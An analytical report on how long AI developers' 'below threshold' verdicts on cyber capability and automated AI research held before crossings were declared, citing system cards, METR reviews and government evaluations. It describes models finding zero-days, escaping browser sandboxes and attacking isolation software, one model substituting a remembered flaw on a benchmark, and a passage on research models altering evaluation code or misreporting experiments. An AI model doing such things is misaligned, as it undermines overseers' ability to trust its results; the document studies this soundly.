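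On 18 December 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for programming, to be below its High threshold for cybersecurity, but said it expected a model to cross that threshold soon. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, as High.

Each earlier verdict's duration is the number of days from its publication to 5 February 2026. The GPT-4o verdict was published on 8 August 2024, so it lasted 546 days.

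| Published | Model | Verdict on cybersecurity | Days to the next verdict listed | Remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2024 | GPT-4o | Low | 119 | 546 days |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | Below High | 132 | 427 days |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | Below High | 113 | 295 days |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Below High | 126 | 182 days |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Below High | 7 | 56 days |
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High; crossing expected soon | 49 | 49 days |
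| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, as a precaution | | interval ends |

The six values total 1,555 days, so their mean is 259 days. The median is about 239 days, halfway between the two middle values, 295 and 182. The first-exclusion interval is 546 days and the last-exclusion gap is 49 days.

Four of OpenAI's six reassurances about hacking lasted at least 182 days, so quoting only the 49-day gap would make them seem shorter-lived than most were. The gap also depends on when OpenAI released its models. If it had released neither of the December models, the gap would have been 182 days, with no change in GPT-5.3-Codex's capability.

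The median is less sensitive to which releases are counted. OpenAI dates its first model at High to February 2026, so deep research and ChatGPT agent were not at High when they came out. Including them would add values of 345 and 203 days and raise the median only to 249 days. Averaging over days instead of documents removes this sensitivity. On a random day between August 2024 and February 2026, an average of 273 days remained before the first model reached High, however many verdicts OpenAI had published.

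None of these averages would have been much use in advance. A planner who allowed 49 days after the GPT-4o verdict would have been ready more than 16 months early, while one who allowed 239 days after the GPT-5.2-Codex verdict would have been about six months late. The evidence published with each verdict was a better guide. GPT-4o could solve hardly any professional challenges, while OpenAI expected GPT-5.2-Codex or a close successor to be the last model below the threshold. OpenAI gave that warning 49 days before a model crossed the threshold, compared with 142 days for its biology warning and 87 for Anthropic's.

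All of these figures use a precautionary end point. The GPT-5.6 system card of 9 July 2026 contains firmer evidence. OpenAI had replaced its old capture-the-flag challenges with 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex usually failed, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the new set. All three GPT-5.6 models exceeded OpenAI's mark for High on that test, and OpenAI wrote that the two smaller ones "do reach" the threshold.

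If only a positive finding counts as the end, each interval grows by up to 154 days. The interval from the first exclusion increases from 546 to at most 700 days, or by up to 28%. The interval from the last exclusion, which is the shortest, changes most in proportion, from 49 to at most 203 days, or up to roughly four times as long.

### From High to Critical

A model reaches the Critical level if it can exploit unknown flaws (zero-days) in many hardened critical systems unaided, or if it can run new kinds of attack when given a general goal. An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw, and hardened systems have extra defences that make such attacks difficult.

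OpenAI ruled out this level for Sol in the GPT-5.6 card, and 54 days later it declared that Astra had reached it. The table gives the other starting points, with both possible endpoints.

| Counted from | Date | To "cannot rule out", 7 August 2026 | To the positive finding, 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's grade of Low | 8 August 2024 | 729 days | 754 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model at High | 5 February 2026 | 183 days | 208 days |
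| The preview of GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | 42 days | 67 days |
| The GPT-5.6 system card | 9 July 2026 | 29 days | 54 days |

GPT-4o's rating excluded Critical as well as High, so the interval is 754 days when measured from the first rating that excluded Critical, though it begins under an older version of the framework. The 208 days from the first High rating are more relevant to planning, because Critical was then the next level a model could reach. OpenAI also kept GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at High during that time.

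The last exclusion before Critical was shorter than the last one before High, whether both are measured to a precaution or to a positive finding. The GPT-5.6 card was 29 days old when OpenAI could no longer rule Critical out, while the interval for High that ended with a precaution was 49 days. Measured to a positive finding, the intervals were 54 days for Critical and as many as 203 for High. The 54 and 49 days are not a fair comparison because only the first ends with a positive finding. With one crossing at each level, the difference could easily be an accident of release dates.

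Few people would have expected a crossing so soon from the outside testing done in July. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models' ability to attack computer systems, had told OpenAI that Sol was level with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks with several stages, Sol's average success rate was 28%, about three percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's, while Astra's was 59%.

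### Why OpenAI kept Sol below Critical

In July, OpenAI relied mainly on an internal test called VulnLMP. OpenAI staff gave Sol real, widely used and well-defended software, including browsers, and a research setup that let it pursue many lines of investigation at once. OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead. For stronger evidence, it required a result that others could reproduce and that a separate checking system confirmed.

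Sol kept its research going for days, reproduced crashes and analysed their causes. In some cases it gained partial control over the target program, and it got further with one flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to cause a crash. It did not produce a complete working attack. OpenAI said Sol had searched widely enough but fell short because it was bad at judging which leads deserved deeper work and at turning a crash into something an attacker could use.

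Anthropic and OpenAI cite similarly poor judgement when they place their models below the upper biology thresholds. In cyber, that reason no longer held for OpenAI's next major model. The comparison is limited because a model can test an exploit within minutes and learn from the failure, while a biology experiment may take weeks. But the cyber case is a reason to be careful about ruling out a threshold because a model has poor judgement.

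### What Astra did

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra had to attack a browser and the core of an operating system. Astra had the source code, common research tools and web access, and could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. OpenAI's experts watched for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

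In the browser test, Astra found several unknown flaws and, after 29 hours, produced a complete attack that escaped the browser's isolation from the rest of the computer. The experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra found a flaw and used it to raise an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

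Sol stayed at High because it had partial successes but no complete attack, even with OpenAI supervising and redirecting its research. That reason does not apply to Astra, which completed attacks on two hardened targets with less direction.

Scores on the other tests moved in the same direction. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use current software and hardware with no planted flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the scores for both versions of ExploitBench and for ExploitGym. The remaining figures come from Irregular or OpenAI.

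| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, new version | The same kind of task with 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into working exploits | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
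| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to parts of OpenAI's own isolation systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Attack current real systems | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attacks with several stages, average success | 27% | 59% |

In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw it remembered in the same software. OpenAI concluded that Astra's perfect score might be inflated, so it built the new version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did more than three times as well as Sol on the new version, and it discovered two zero-days in the process.

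Even FrontierCyber scores are hard to compare between reports. In July, Irregular found that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%. By September the test had changed, and the same model solved 34 of 226, or 15%. Its success rate on challenges rated Hard rose from about 5% to 17%. Comparing Astra's September score with Sol's July score would therefore overstate the improvement, so only the September scores are comparable.

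### How well the evidence fits the definition

OpenAI set no numerical cut-off for Critical on these tests, so the rating depends on expert judgement of all the evidence. The July verdict was based on different tests. OpenAI retired VulnLMP before the Astra card and reported the new expert-led assessment only for Astra. Nobody outside the company can tell how Sol would have done with the same 64 copies and the same time, so some of the apparent jump could come from a better test setup.

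I doubt that explains most of it, since Sol and Astra were also tested on the same September version of FrontierCyber, and Astra solved more than twice as many challenges as Sol.

The definition requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and this part has the least support. OpenAI described complete attacks on one browser and one operating system but did not name them because some of the flaws may still be unpatched. Irregular found severe zero-days in a database system, a browser component and a mobile device, but it observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of Irregular's seven Elite challenges. Irregular found the browser flaw with the browser's isolation switched off, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to take over an ordinary user's machine.

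Both sets of results can be right. Irregular tested without internet access, while OpenAI allowed web access and let many copies of Astra work for more than a day. The companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Astra took between 12 and 41 hours on each of OpenAI's targets and needed no expert ideas, so it is reasonable to suppose that more computing time would produce more successes elsewhere. But that inference rests on two cases, and a stricter reader could have concluded only that the capability "cannot be ruled out". The interval would then still end on 7 August, but with a weaker conclusion.

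### Anthropic's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that every member of the forum, an industry body for AI developers, names advanced cyber threats as a key risk in its safety framework, but that setting and evaluating thresholds for them is challenging. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, has no cyber threshold, so Anthropic bases its verdicts on cyber capability on a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It published that framework, which sorts capabilities into tiers, to meet a legal requirement.

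Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, does not trigger Tier 2. In the wording thezvi quotes, a model at that tier can "conduct cyber operations completely and autonomously, with novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence". Adaptive persistence presumably means keeping a foothold in a system while its defenders respond. OpenAI's first condition for Critical does not require this, so a model that can break into hardened software but cannot sustain an operation against active defenders could be Critical at OpenAI and below Tier 2 at Anthropic.

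Astra may be such a model. In Irregular's tests of evading detection, it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for Sol. Almost all of its improvement was in finding flaws, exploiting them and completing staged attacks. It is therefore quite possible that Anthropic would have kept Astra below Tier 2 and that OpenAI would have rated Mythos 5.2 as Critical.

The two models' published scores are close. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 ExploitGym challenges, or 39.2%, which is about three-quarters of the way from Sol's score to Astra's. The companies may have allowed different amounts of time or computing, and some challenges have no solution. ExploitGym starts from known flaws, so it tests only half of OpenAI's first condition.

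Mythos 5.2 is strong at finding flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. A Mozilla engineer said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches of the Firefox browser. But finding a flaw is often much easier than exploiting it, as Sol's results showed. Anthropic would need an assessment like OpenAI's browser test to show whether the model reaches the Critical threshold.

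### Similar models, different responses

The question of unequal verdicts had come up before Astra. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release and gave selected partners access for defensive security work. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so crossing one could not have forced the decision. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the cost of the accompanying programme to secure critical software at more than $100 million. It also reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and that some pointed to GPT-5.5 being on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's cyber capability as High.

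If the two models were equally capable, either Anthropic was unusually cautious or OpenAI gave a High rating to a model that needed stronger measures. Benchmark scores can't show which is true, because two models can score alike on known flaws but differ in whether they can complete an attack on a new one. Irregular found Sol and GPT-5.5 close, but the UK AI Security Institute found Sol clearly better at attacking simulated networks, which gives some reason for caution about such comparisons.

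The absence of a cyber threshold also drew criticism. *Claude Mythos The System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that leaving cyber out of the policy's main categories may have been a mistake, particularly as Anthropic already knew about Mythos when it issued that version. The post also suggests that Anthropic may have left cyber out deliberately and dealt with it through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Either way, Anthropic acted as if a serious threshold had been crossed but declared no crossing, so outsiders have no date to record.

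Since then, the two companies' restrictions on users have become more similar than their assessments of capability. OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced cyber functions to selected testers and defenders. Anthropic blocks penetration testing and exploit generation in Fable 5.2 and requires most organisations to apply for access to the less restricted Mythos. The companies' internal requirements still differ, because OpenAI's Critical rating also requires safeguards during development.

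In its interval calculations, this report treats Anthropic's Tier 2 exclusion as right-censored because it was still in force on 9 November, 69 days after OpenAI declared Astra Critical. The two thresholds have different criteria, so the 69 days do not measure how far Anthropic's models were behind. thezvi makes the same complaint about Tier 2 as about CB-2, and without a stated trigger it is hard to tell whether Anthropic's models are close to the tier.

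### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's Cyber Uplift Level 1 covers significant help to people pursuing high-impact attacks, so it resembles OpenAI's High threshold more than its Critical one. In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by thezvi, Google wrote that it could not rule out "the unmitigated model approaching" this level, so it added safeguards.

The word "approaching" makes the statement hard to classify, because a model can approach a threshold while remaining below it. Google's statement is therefore weaker than OpenAI's about Astra on 7 August. Counting it as a crossing would date Google's crossing to Argon's announcement on 30 September 2026, almost eight months after OpenAI first treated a model as High. Counting it as a statement that the model was still below the threshold would leave Google's interval without an end date. This reading is closer to the wording,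 but Google's decision to add safeguards suggests that it no longer wanted to rely only on the model's lack of capability. thezvi also complained that he often could not tell what the scores in the report meant, so it is hard for an outsider to settle the question from the test results.

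## Developers' documents on the automation of AI research

Anthropic declared a threshold for automated AI research met on 10 November 2026, and OpenAI did the same on 17 November. OpenAI's declaration is about a specific model, GPT-6.2 Astra, while Anthropic's is about the pace at which it expects its models to improve. Anthropic's last statement ruling out a crossing came one day, 49 days or 88 days before its declaration, depending on which document counts as the last one. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had already passed the threshold by July, in which case the company published three such statements after the crossing.

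### What Anthropic means by a doubling

One way a model could meet Anthropic's threshold is by being able to replace the company's whole research staff. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that the model does not seem close to this, and the company's own monitoring suggests the same. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude carries out. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from below 1% in February. Leading here means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area.

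The other route is a doubling in the pace of progress, which was the subject of the dispute that autumn. Zinner quotes the policy's definition and its conditions. One year must bring as much progress as two years at the baseline pace. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so hiring many people or buying many computers would not be enough. The trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continued.

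Doubling progress is much harder than doubling the output of researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own speed. Even an accurate figure of 12 would not mean 12 times the progress. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times faster, while the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run, takes as long as before. The work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time, so the overall speed-up is only about 1.85 times.

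Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated the gain in researchers' output from a count of merged code instead of a poll. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the gain was more than a factor of 2 in every model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns output per researcher, so it cannot show that Anthropic had met the threshold.

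### The exclusions of February and August

Anthropic ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, as it was then worded, on 10 February 2026, 273 days before the declaration. SOFX (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that when it released the previous model in the line, Opus 4.5, it "knew future models would be close" to the threshold then in force.

Anthropic set out its reasoning in a risk report that month, relying heavily on unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used the model. In its original review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing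 answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. Six months after that review, Anthropic declared that its threshold had been met in this way.

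By August 2026, Anthropic could no longer cite failed tests as evidence that its models' abilities were limited. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered gains. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with "noticeably less conviction". The company had to estimate the pace of research directly, and its public report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling.

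*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence was consistent with this, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to 2.

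Anthropic had used a different standard in biology, where it ended the exclusion with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a crossing. By that standard, a private admission that a crossing was plausible would have ended the AI-research exclusion no later than August 2026, 185 days after the verdict on Opus 4.6. The declaration came 88 days later. The policy's wording may explain part of the difference. It requires Anthropic to act on a doubling that it will "observe or expect", which sounds more like a best estimate than a failure to rule something out.

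### From Opus 5.5 to the second amendment

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) dates the August risk report to the 14th. Anthropic twice amended its prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself and its risks to people who might buy its shares.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What it contained on automated research | Days to 10 November |
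|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | Research faster, "not yet by a factor of 2" | 88 |
| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times | 49 |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic might notice an acceleration only afterwards | 15 |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold | 8 |
| 5 November | METR's two reviews | Pace roughly doubled; a crossing by 15 July plausible | 5 |
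| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Model below the threshold, with uncertainty | 1 |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Threshold met, on expectation | 0 |

The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). A speed-up of "at least" 1.5 could be 2. Still, Anthropic cannot have thought in September that it had met the threshold, because six weeks later it wrote only that it might meet it imminently.

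The first amendment also contained the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." The sentence names no model, so it does not start an interval under the coding rules. The phrase "may imminently meet" is a warning that came eight days before the crossing. In the other two domains, the shortest notice from a comparable warning was 49 days, from OpenAI's remark about hacking in December 2025.

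The last-exclusion gap is 88 days when measured from the August report, 49 from the Opus 5.5 card, and one from the Mythos 5.2 card. The August report is the last exclusion that covered Anthropic's research as a whole, so the 88-day count starts and ends with a judgment about the whole company. The other two counts start with a document about a single model.

In the original version of its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". A week later it added that it had "in the past not identified" one in time. The date on which Anthropic declares a threshold crossed is therefore the latest the crossing could have happened, and the true interval may be shorter.

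Zinner found no separate announcement of the crossing in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company selling shares has a strong legal reason to disclose a risk in its prospectus, and a weaker one to disclose it in a system card. That may be why the determination appeared first in a filing, although Anthropic may also have reached its decision only that week.

### How both November verdicts can be true

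In the Mythos 5.2 card, which covers one model, Anthropic said it believed that using the model internally does not double the company's overall research pace. The second amendment also covers progress that Anthropic had not yet made. A company could accurately make both statements if it were improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate and expected to reach 2.3 times with the next generation.

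Anthropic also had a stronger model in-house at the time. METR's reviewers knew the unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express reports that they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. According to thezvi, Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, while METR's estimate of the pace includes Model 4. So even if nobody at Anthropic had made a forecast, the company had better evidence for a high pace than the released model could provide.

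These training dates also show the delay between when a model gains its capabilities and when the public can read an assessment of them. If Mythos 5.2 finished training in August or September, that delay was between 40 and 100 days.

thezvi accepts that the two documents can be consistent, but thinks the verdict on Mythos 5.2 was wrong. His argument is that nobody can confidently place a model below 2 when the best estimate is 1.88 and the range extends above 2. He adds that Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the released model to keep it under the line. The only evidence for this is that METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Developers change models before release for many reasons, so the suspicion is weak. The complaint about confidence is stronger, though Anthropic did call its assessment uncertain.

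Outsiders cannot check the expectation behind the declaration. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when it expects it. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models.

### How METR estimated the pace

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, together with its review of the August risk report. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, computing use and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

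The main published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = (points gained per year after October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year before it)

METR estimates the speed-up at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A speed-up of 1.9 would mean, for example, that the score had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 a year. METR's overall judgement, which also used the evidence it could not publish, was that the pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

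Anthropic had earlier described its progress as a one-time jump, but in the Mythos 5.2 card it wrote that a change of slope now fits the scores better. The distinction matters because a single exceptional model can make a year's progress look fast even if progress then returns to its old rate. thezvi says the unreleased models account for the new finding, since the public ones still fit a jump followed by the old trend. An outsider working from released models could therefore have defended an exclusion that Anthropic's own data no longer supported.

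The estimate of 1.88, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28, probably comes from Anthropic. thezvi, who cites it when discussing the Mythos 5.2 card, calls it only "their" estimate, but he gives METR's result separately, with a wider interval. The calculation apparently fitted the trend 100 times, and 32 of the fits gave a speed-up of 2 or more. If those fits represent the uncertainty fairly, the chance that Anthropic was at or above 2 was about one in three, before counting any doubt about the index itself. METR's similar estimate of 1.9 adds little confirmation, since both appear to rest on much the same scores.

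*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. One explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic was catching up. thezvi notes that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the original Epoch index and has now drawn level, which could account for some of its acceleration. METR listed an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

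METR tentatively estimates that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, and that other causes were more important in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a burst of hiring, a new store of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not account for how long it lasted.

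Combining that 80% with the policy's definition gives a lower figure than the headline. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9. If AI contributed 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been 1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.18. Actual progress is then about 1.6 times what Anthropic would have achieved without AI, well short of a doubling. This assumes the causes add up, though they may have strengthened one another. But part of the policy's baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and against that part even METR's central estimates could support an exclusion.

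*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's assessment, gives METR's reasons for thinking it might instead have underestimated. Some growth rates had recently risen again, and AECI had at times grown more slowly than the models' effects in practice.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark-based measures exaggerate progress, because tests favour tasks that a computer can mark and data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much slower gains. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, so the argument does not refute METR's estimate. But if it is right, progress on well-specified tasks may have doubled while progress on research as a whole rose by less. METR also counted AECI's focus on checkable tasks as a weakness.

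The published evidence cannot settle much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood relative to its policy. The second amendment came five days later.

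### When the exclusion comes after the crossing

In its review of the August risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but disagreed with how Anthropic had described the pace of research. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. A leading indicator here reflects the current pace of research, whereas a benchmark score reflects research done months earlier. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

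METR thought Anthropic might have crossed a threshold by 15 July, and Zinner takes that threshold to be Anthropic's own. If so, counting 118 days from then to the declaration does not require treating two different thresholds as equivalent.

The table gives the time each exclusion had left, measured to each of the two dates. METR's possible crossing is dated "by" 15 July and may have happened earlier, so the figures in the last column are upper limits.

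| Exclusion published | Days to the declaration | Days to a crossing by 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February, Opus 4.6 | 273 | 155 |
| 14 August, risk report | 88 | −30 |
| 22 September, Opus 5.5 | 49 | −69 |
| 9 November, Mythos 5.2 | 1 | −117 |

A negative interval means that the exclusion was false on the day Anthropic published it. The August report is the clearest case, because Anthropic was still judging the models of 15 July a month later. The two cards are less clear, because Anthropic could have passed the threshold with a strong internal model and still have been right that a particular released model was below it.

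The mean duration of the four exclusions is 103 days if the crossing came on 10 November, but at most −15 days if it came by 15 July. Rounding the negative values up to zero would make the exclusions in the second case look very short-lived, when three of the four would have been wrong from the start.

The evidence for July is not strong enough to move the date. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then. The 1.97 figure is just under the threshold and comes from a single indicator, and Anthropic thought its own central estimate was more likely too high than too low. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read the assessment and the policy, concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed". But she had seen evidence that ran to October, so her view supports a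 crossing before 10 November but does not settle whether it happened by July. The declaration remains the best end point for the record, and the July date serves as a test of how misleading that choice could be.

### OpenAI's verdicts

OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, its name for this domain, is based on how useful a model is to researchers. The company can therefore apply the threshold to one model at a time, without working out what caused a year of progress.

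On 17 November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, does not. Unlike OpenAI's first High ratings in biology and cybersecurity, this was a positive finding with no earlier precautionary stage in the published record.

| Exclusion from High | Date | Days to 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 580 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July 2026 | 131 |
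| GPT-6 Astra, by implication | Early September 2026 | About 75 |

The entry for GPT-6 Astra is inferred from a later document. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI described the new Astra as its "first externally released model" to meet High, so it must have considered GPT-6 Astra, which it had already released, to be below that level. This inference is not strictly an exclusion statement. Measured from an explicit statement, the gap is 131 days, but 75 days is closer to the time between the last released model below High and the first to meet it.

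OpenAI based the rating partly on five tests. In one, the model read code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and had to identify what went wrong. In another, it wrote small programs to make calculations run faster on an OpenAI chip. In the other three, it had to shorten the training of a small language model, improve an existing model within fixed limits on time and computing, and train systems for machine-learning competitions. thezvi singles out a very large jump on the small language model test, and thinks the tests are adequate only when combined with OpenAI's experience using the model internally.

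That experience may have been decisive, because OpenAI placed the two models on opposite sides of the threshold even though its own version of the capabilities index puts Sol only slightly behind Astra. Several other tests showed substantial differences, and an index of general ability may not capture what makes a model a good research assistant, but Sol still seems to have fallen only narrowly short of the threshold.

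The word "externally" leaves open whether an unreleased OpenAI model met High earlier. OpenAI uses its models internally before release, and has the same reason as Anthropic to use its strongest ones for research first. But OpenAI could equally have chosen the word to be precise about what it was releasing, and it is not known to have published a verdict that an earlier internal model met High. If an earlier model did, the threshold was crossed before 17 November and all three intervals in the table are too long.

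Once a model reaches High, it also becomes harder to rule out that later models have reached Critical, the next threshold, because OpenAI will have to judge them with evidence that earlier models may have helped to produce. In a passage that thezvi quotes from the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI describes how a model that helps with research could alter evaluation code or results, or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Such changes might look like ordinary work and pass both automated checks and human review.

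The interval for OpenAI's Critical level has not ended. OpenAI's example of that level is producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace of progress, so a company could cross it and still be far below Critical. METR said that a speed-up of up to about three times at Anthropic would not surprise it, although an index score and the time between model generations are different measures of progress.

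## Evaluation reports from government institutes

The companies that issued the verdicts on biology, hacking and AI research judged their own products, mostly with their own tests. Government institutes have no model to sell, and they can give the same task to models from several companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes it as the world's first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety. In the reports covered here, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), recorded which tasks the best models could not yet do, so outsiders can measure how long it took until a model did them. Neither institute published verdicts in these reports on whether a model had crossed a developer's threshold.

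### What models could not do in May 2024

UK AISI ran its first published tests in April 2024 on five models that were already publicly available, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) covered the results on 20 May.

UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* tested models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag challenges, which OpenAI also gave GPT-4o that summer. The best models solved more than half of 83 challenges for high-school students. On 12 challenges for university students, they could sometimes work out what a program did, but made no progress on other kinds of problem. Models did about as well on ten private challenges that UK AISI had commissioned, so they probably had not memorised the answers.

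UK AISI also gave models software tasks to complete without help. Two models completed between 20% and 40% of the tasks that would take an engineer less than an hour. Neither completed any of the longer tasks, which could take a person between four and 20 hours. The models planned well at first, but they did not test their solutions enough or correct their early mistakes.

These findings do not count as exclusion statements under the coding rules, because UK AISI identified the models only by colours and named no threshold. It also wrote that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe". But later results on similar tasks give a rough idea of how long the limits lasted.

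The December 2024 figure in the table comes from the full report on OpenAI's o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The 2023 and 2025 figures come mainly from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) came out on 18 December 2025, and a later table in this section uses that date for the report too. The expert hacking figures come from UK AISI's April 2026 post *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

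| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges for students | Over half at high-school level, few at university level (April 2024) | 90% at a level that covers both (December 2024) |
| Hacking tasks for someone with one to three years' experience | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% on average (late 2025) |
| Hacking tasks for someone with at least ten years' experience | None (before April 2025) | 73% (April 2026) |
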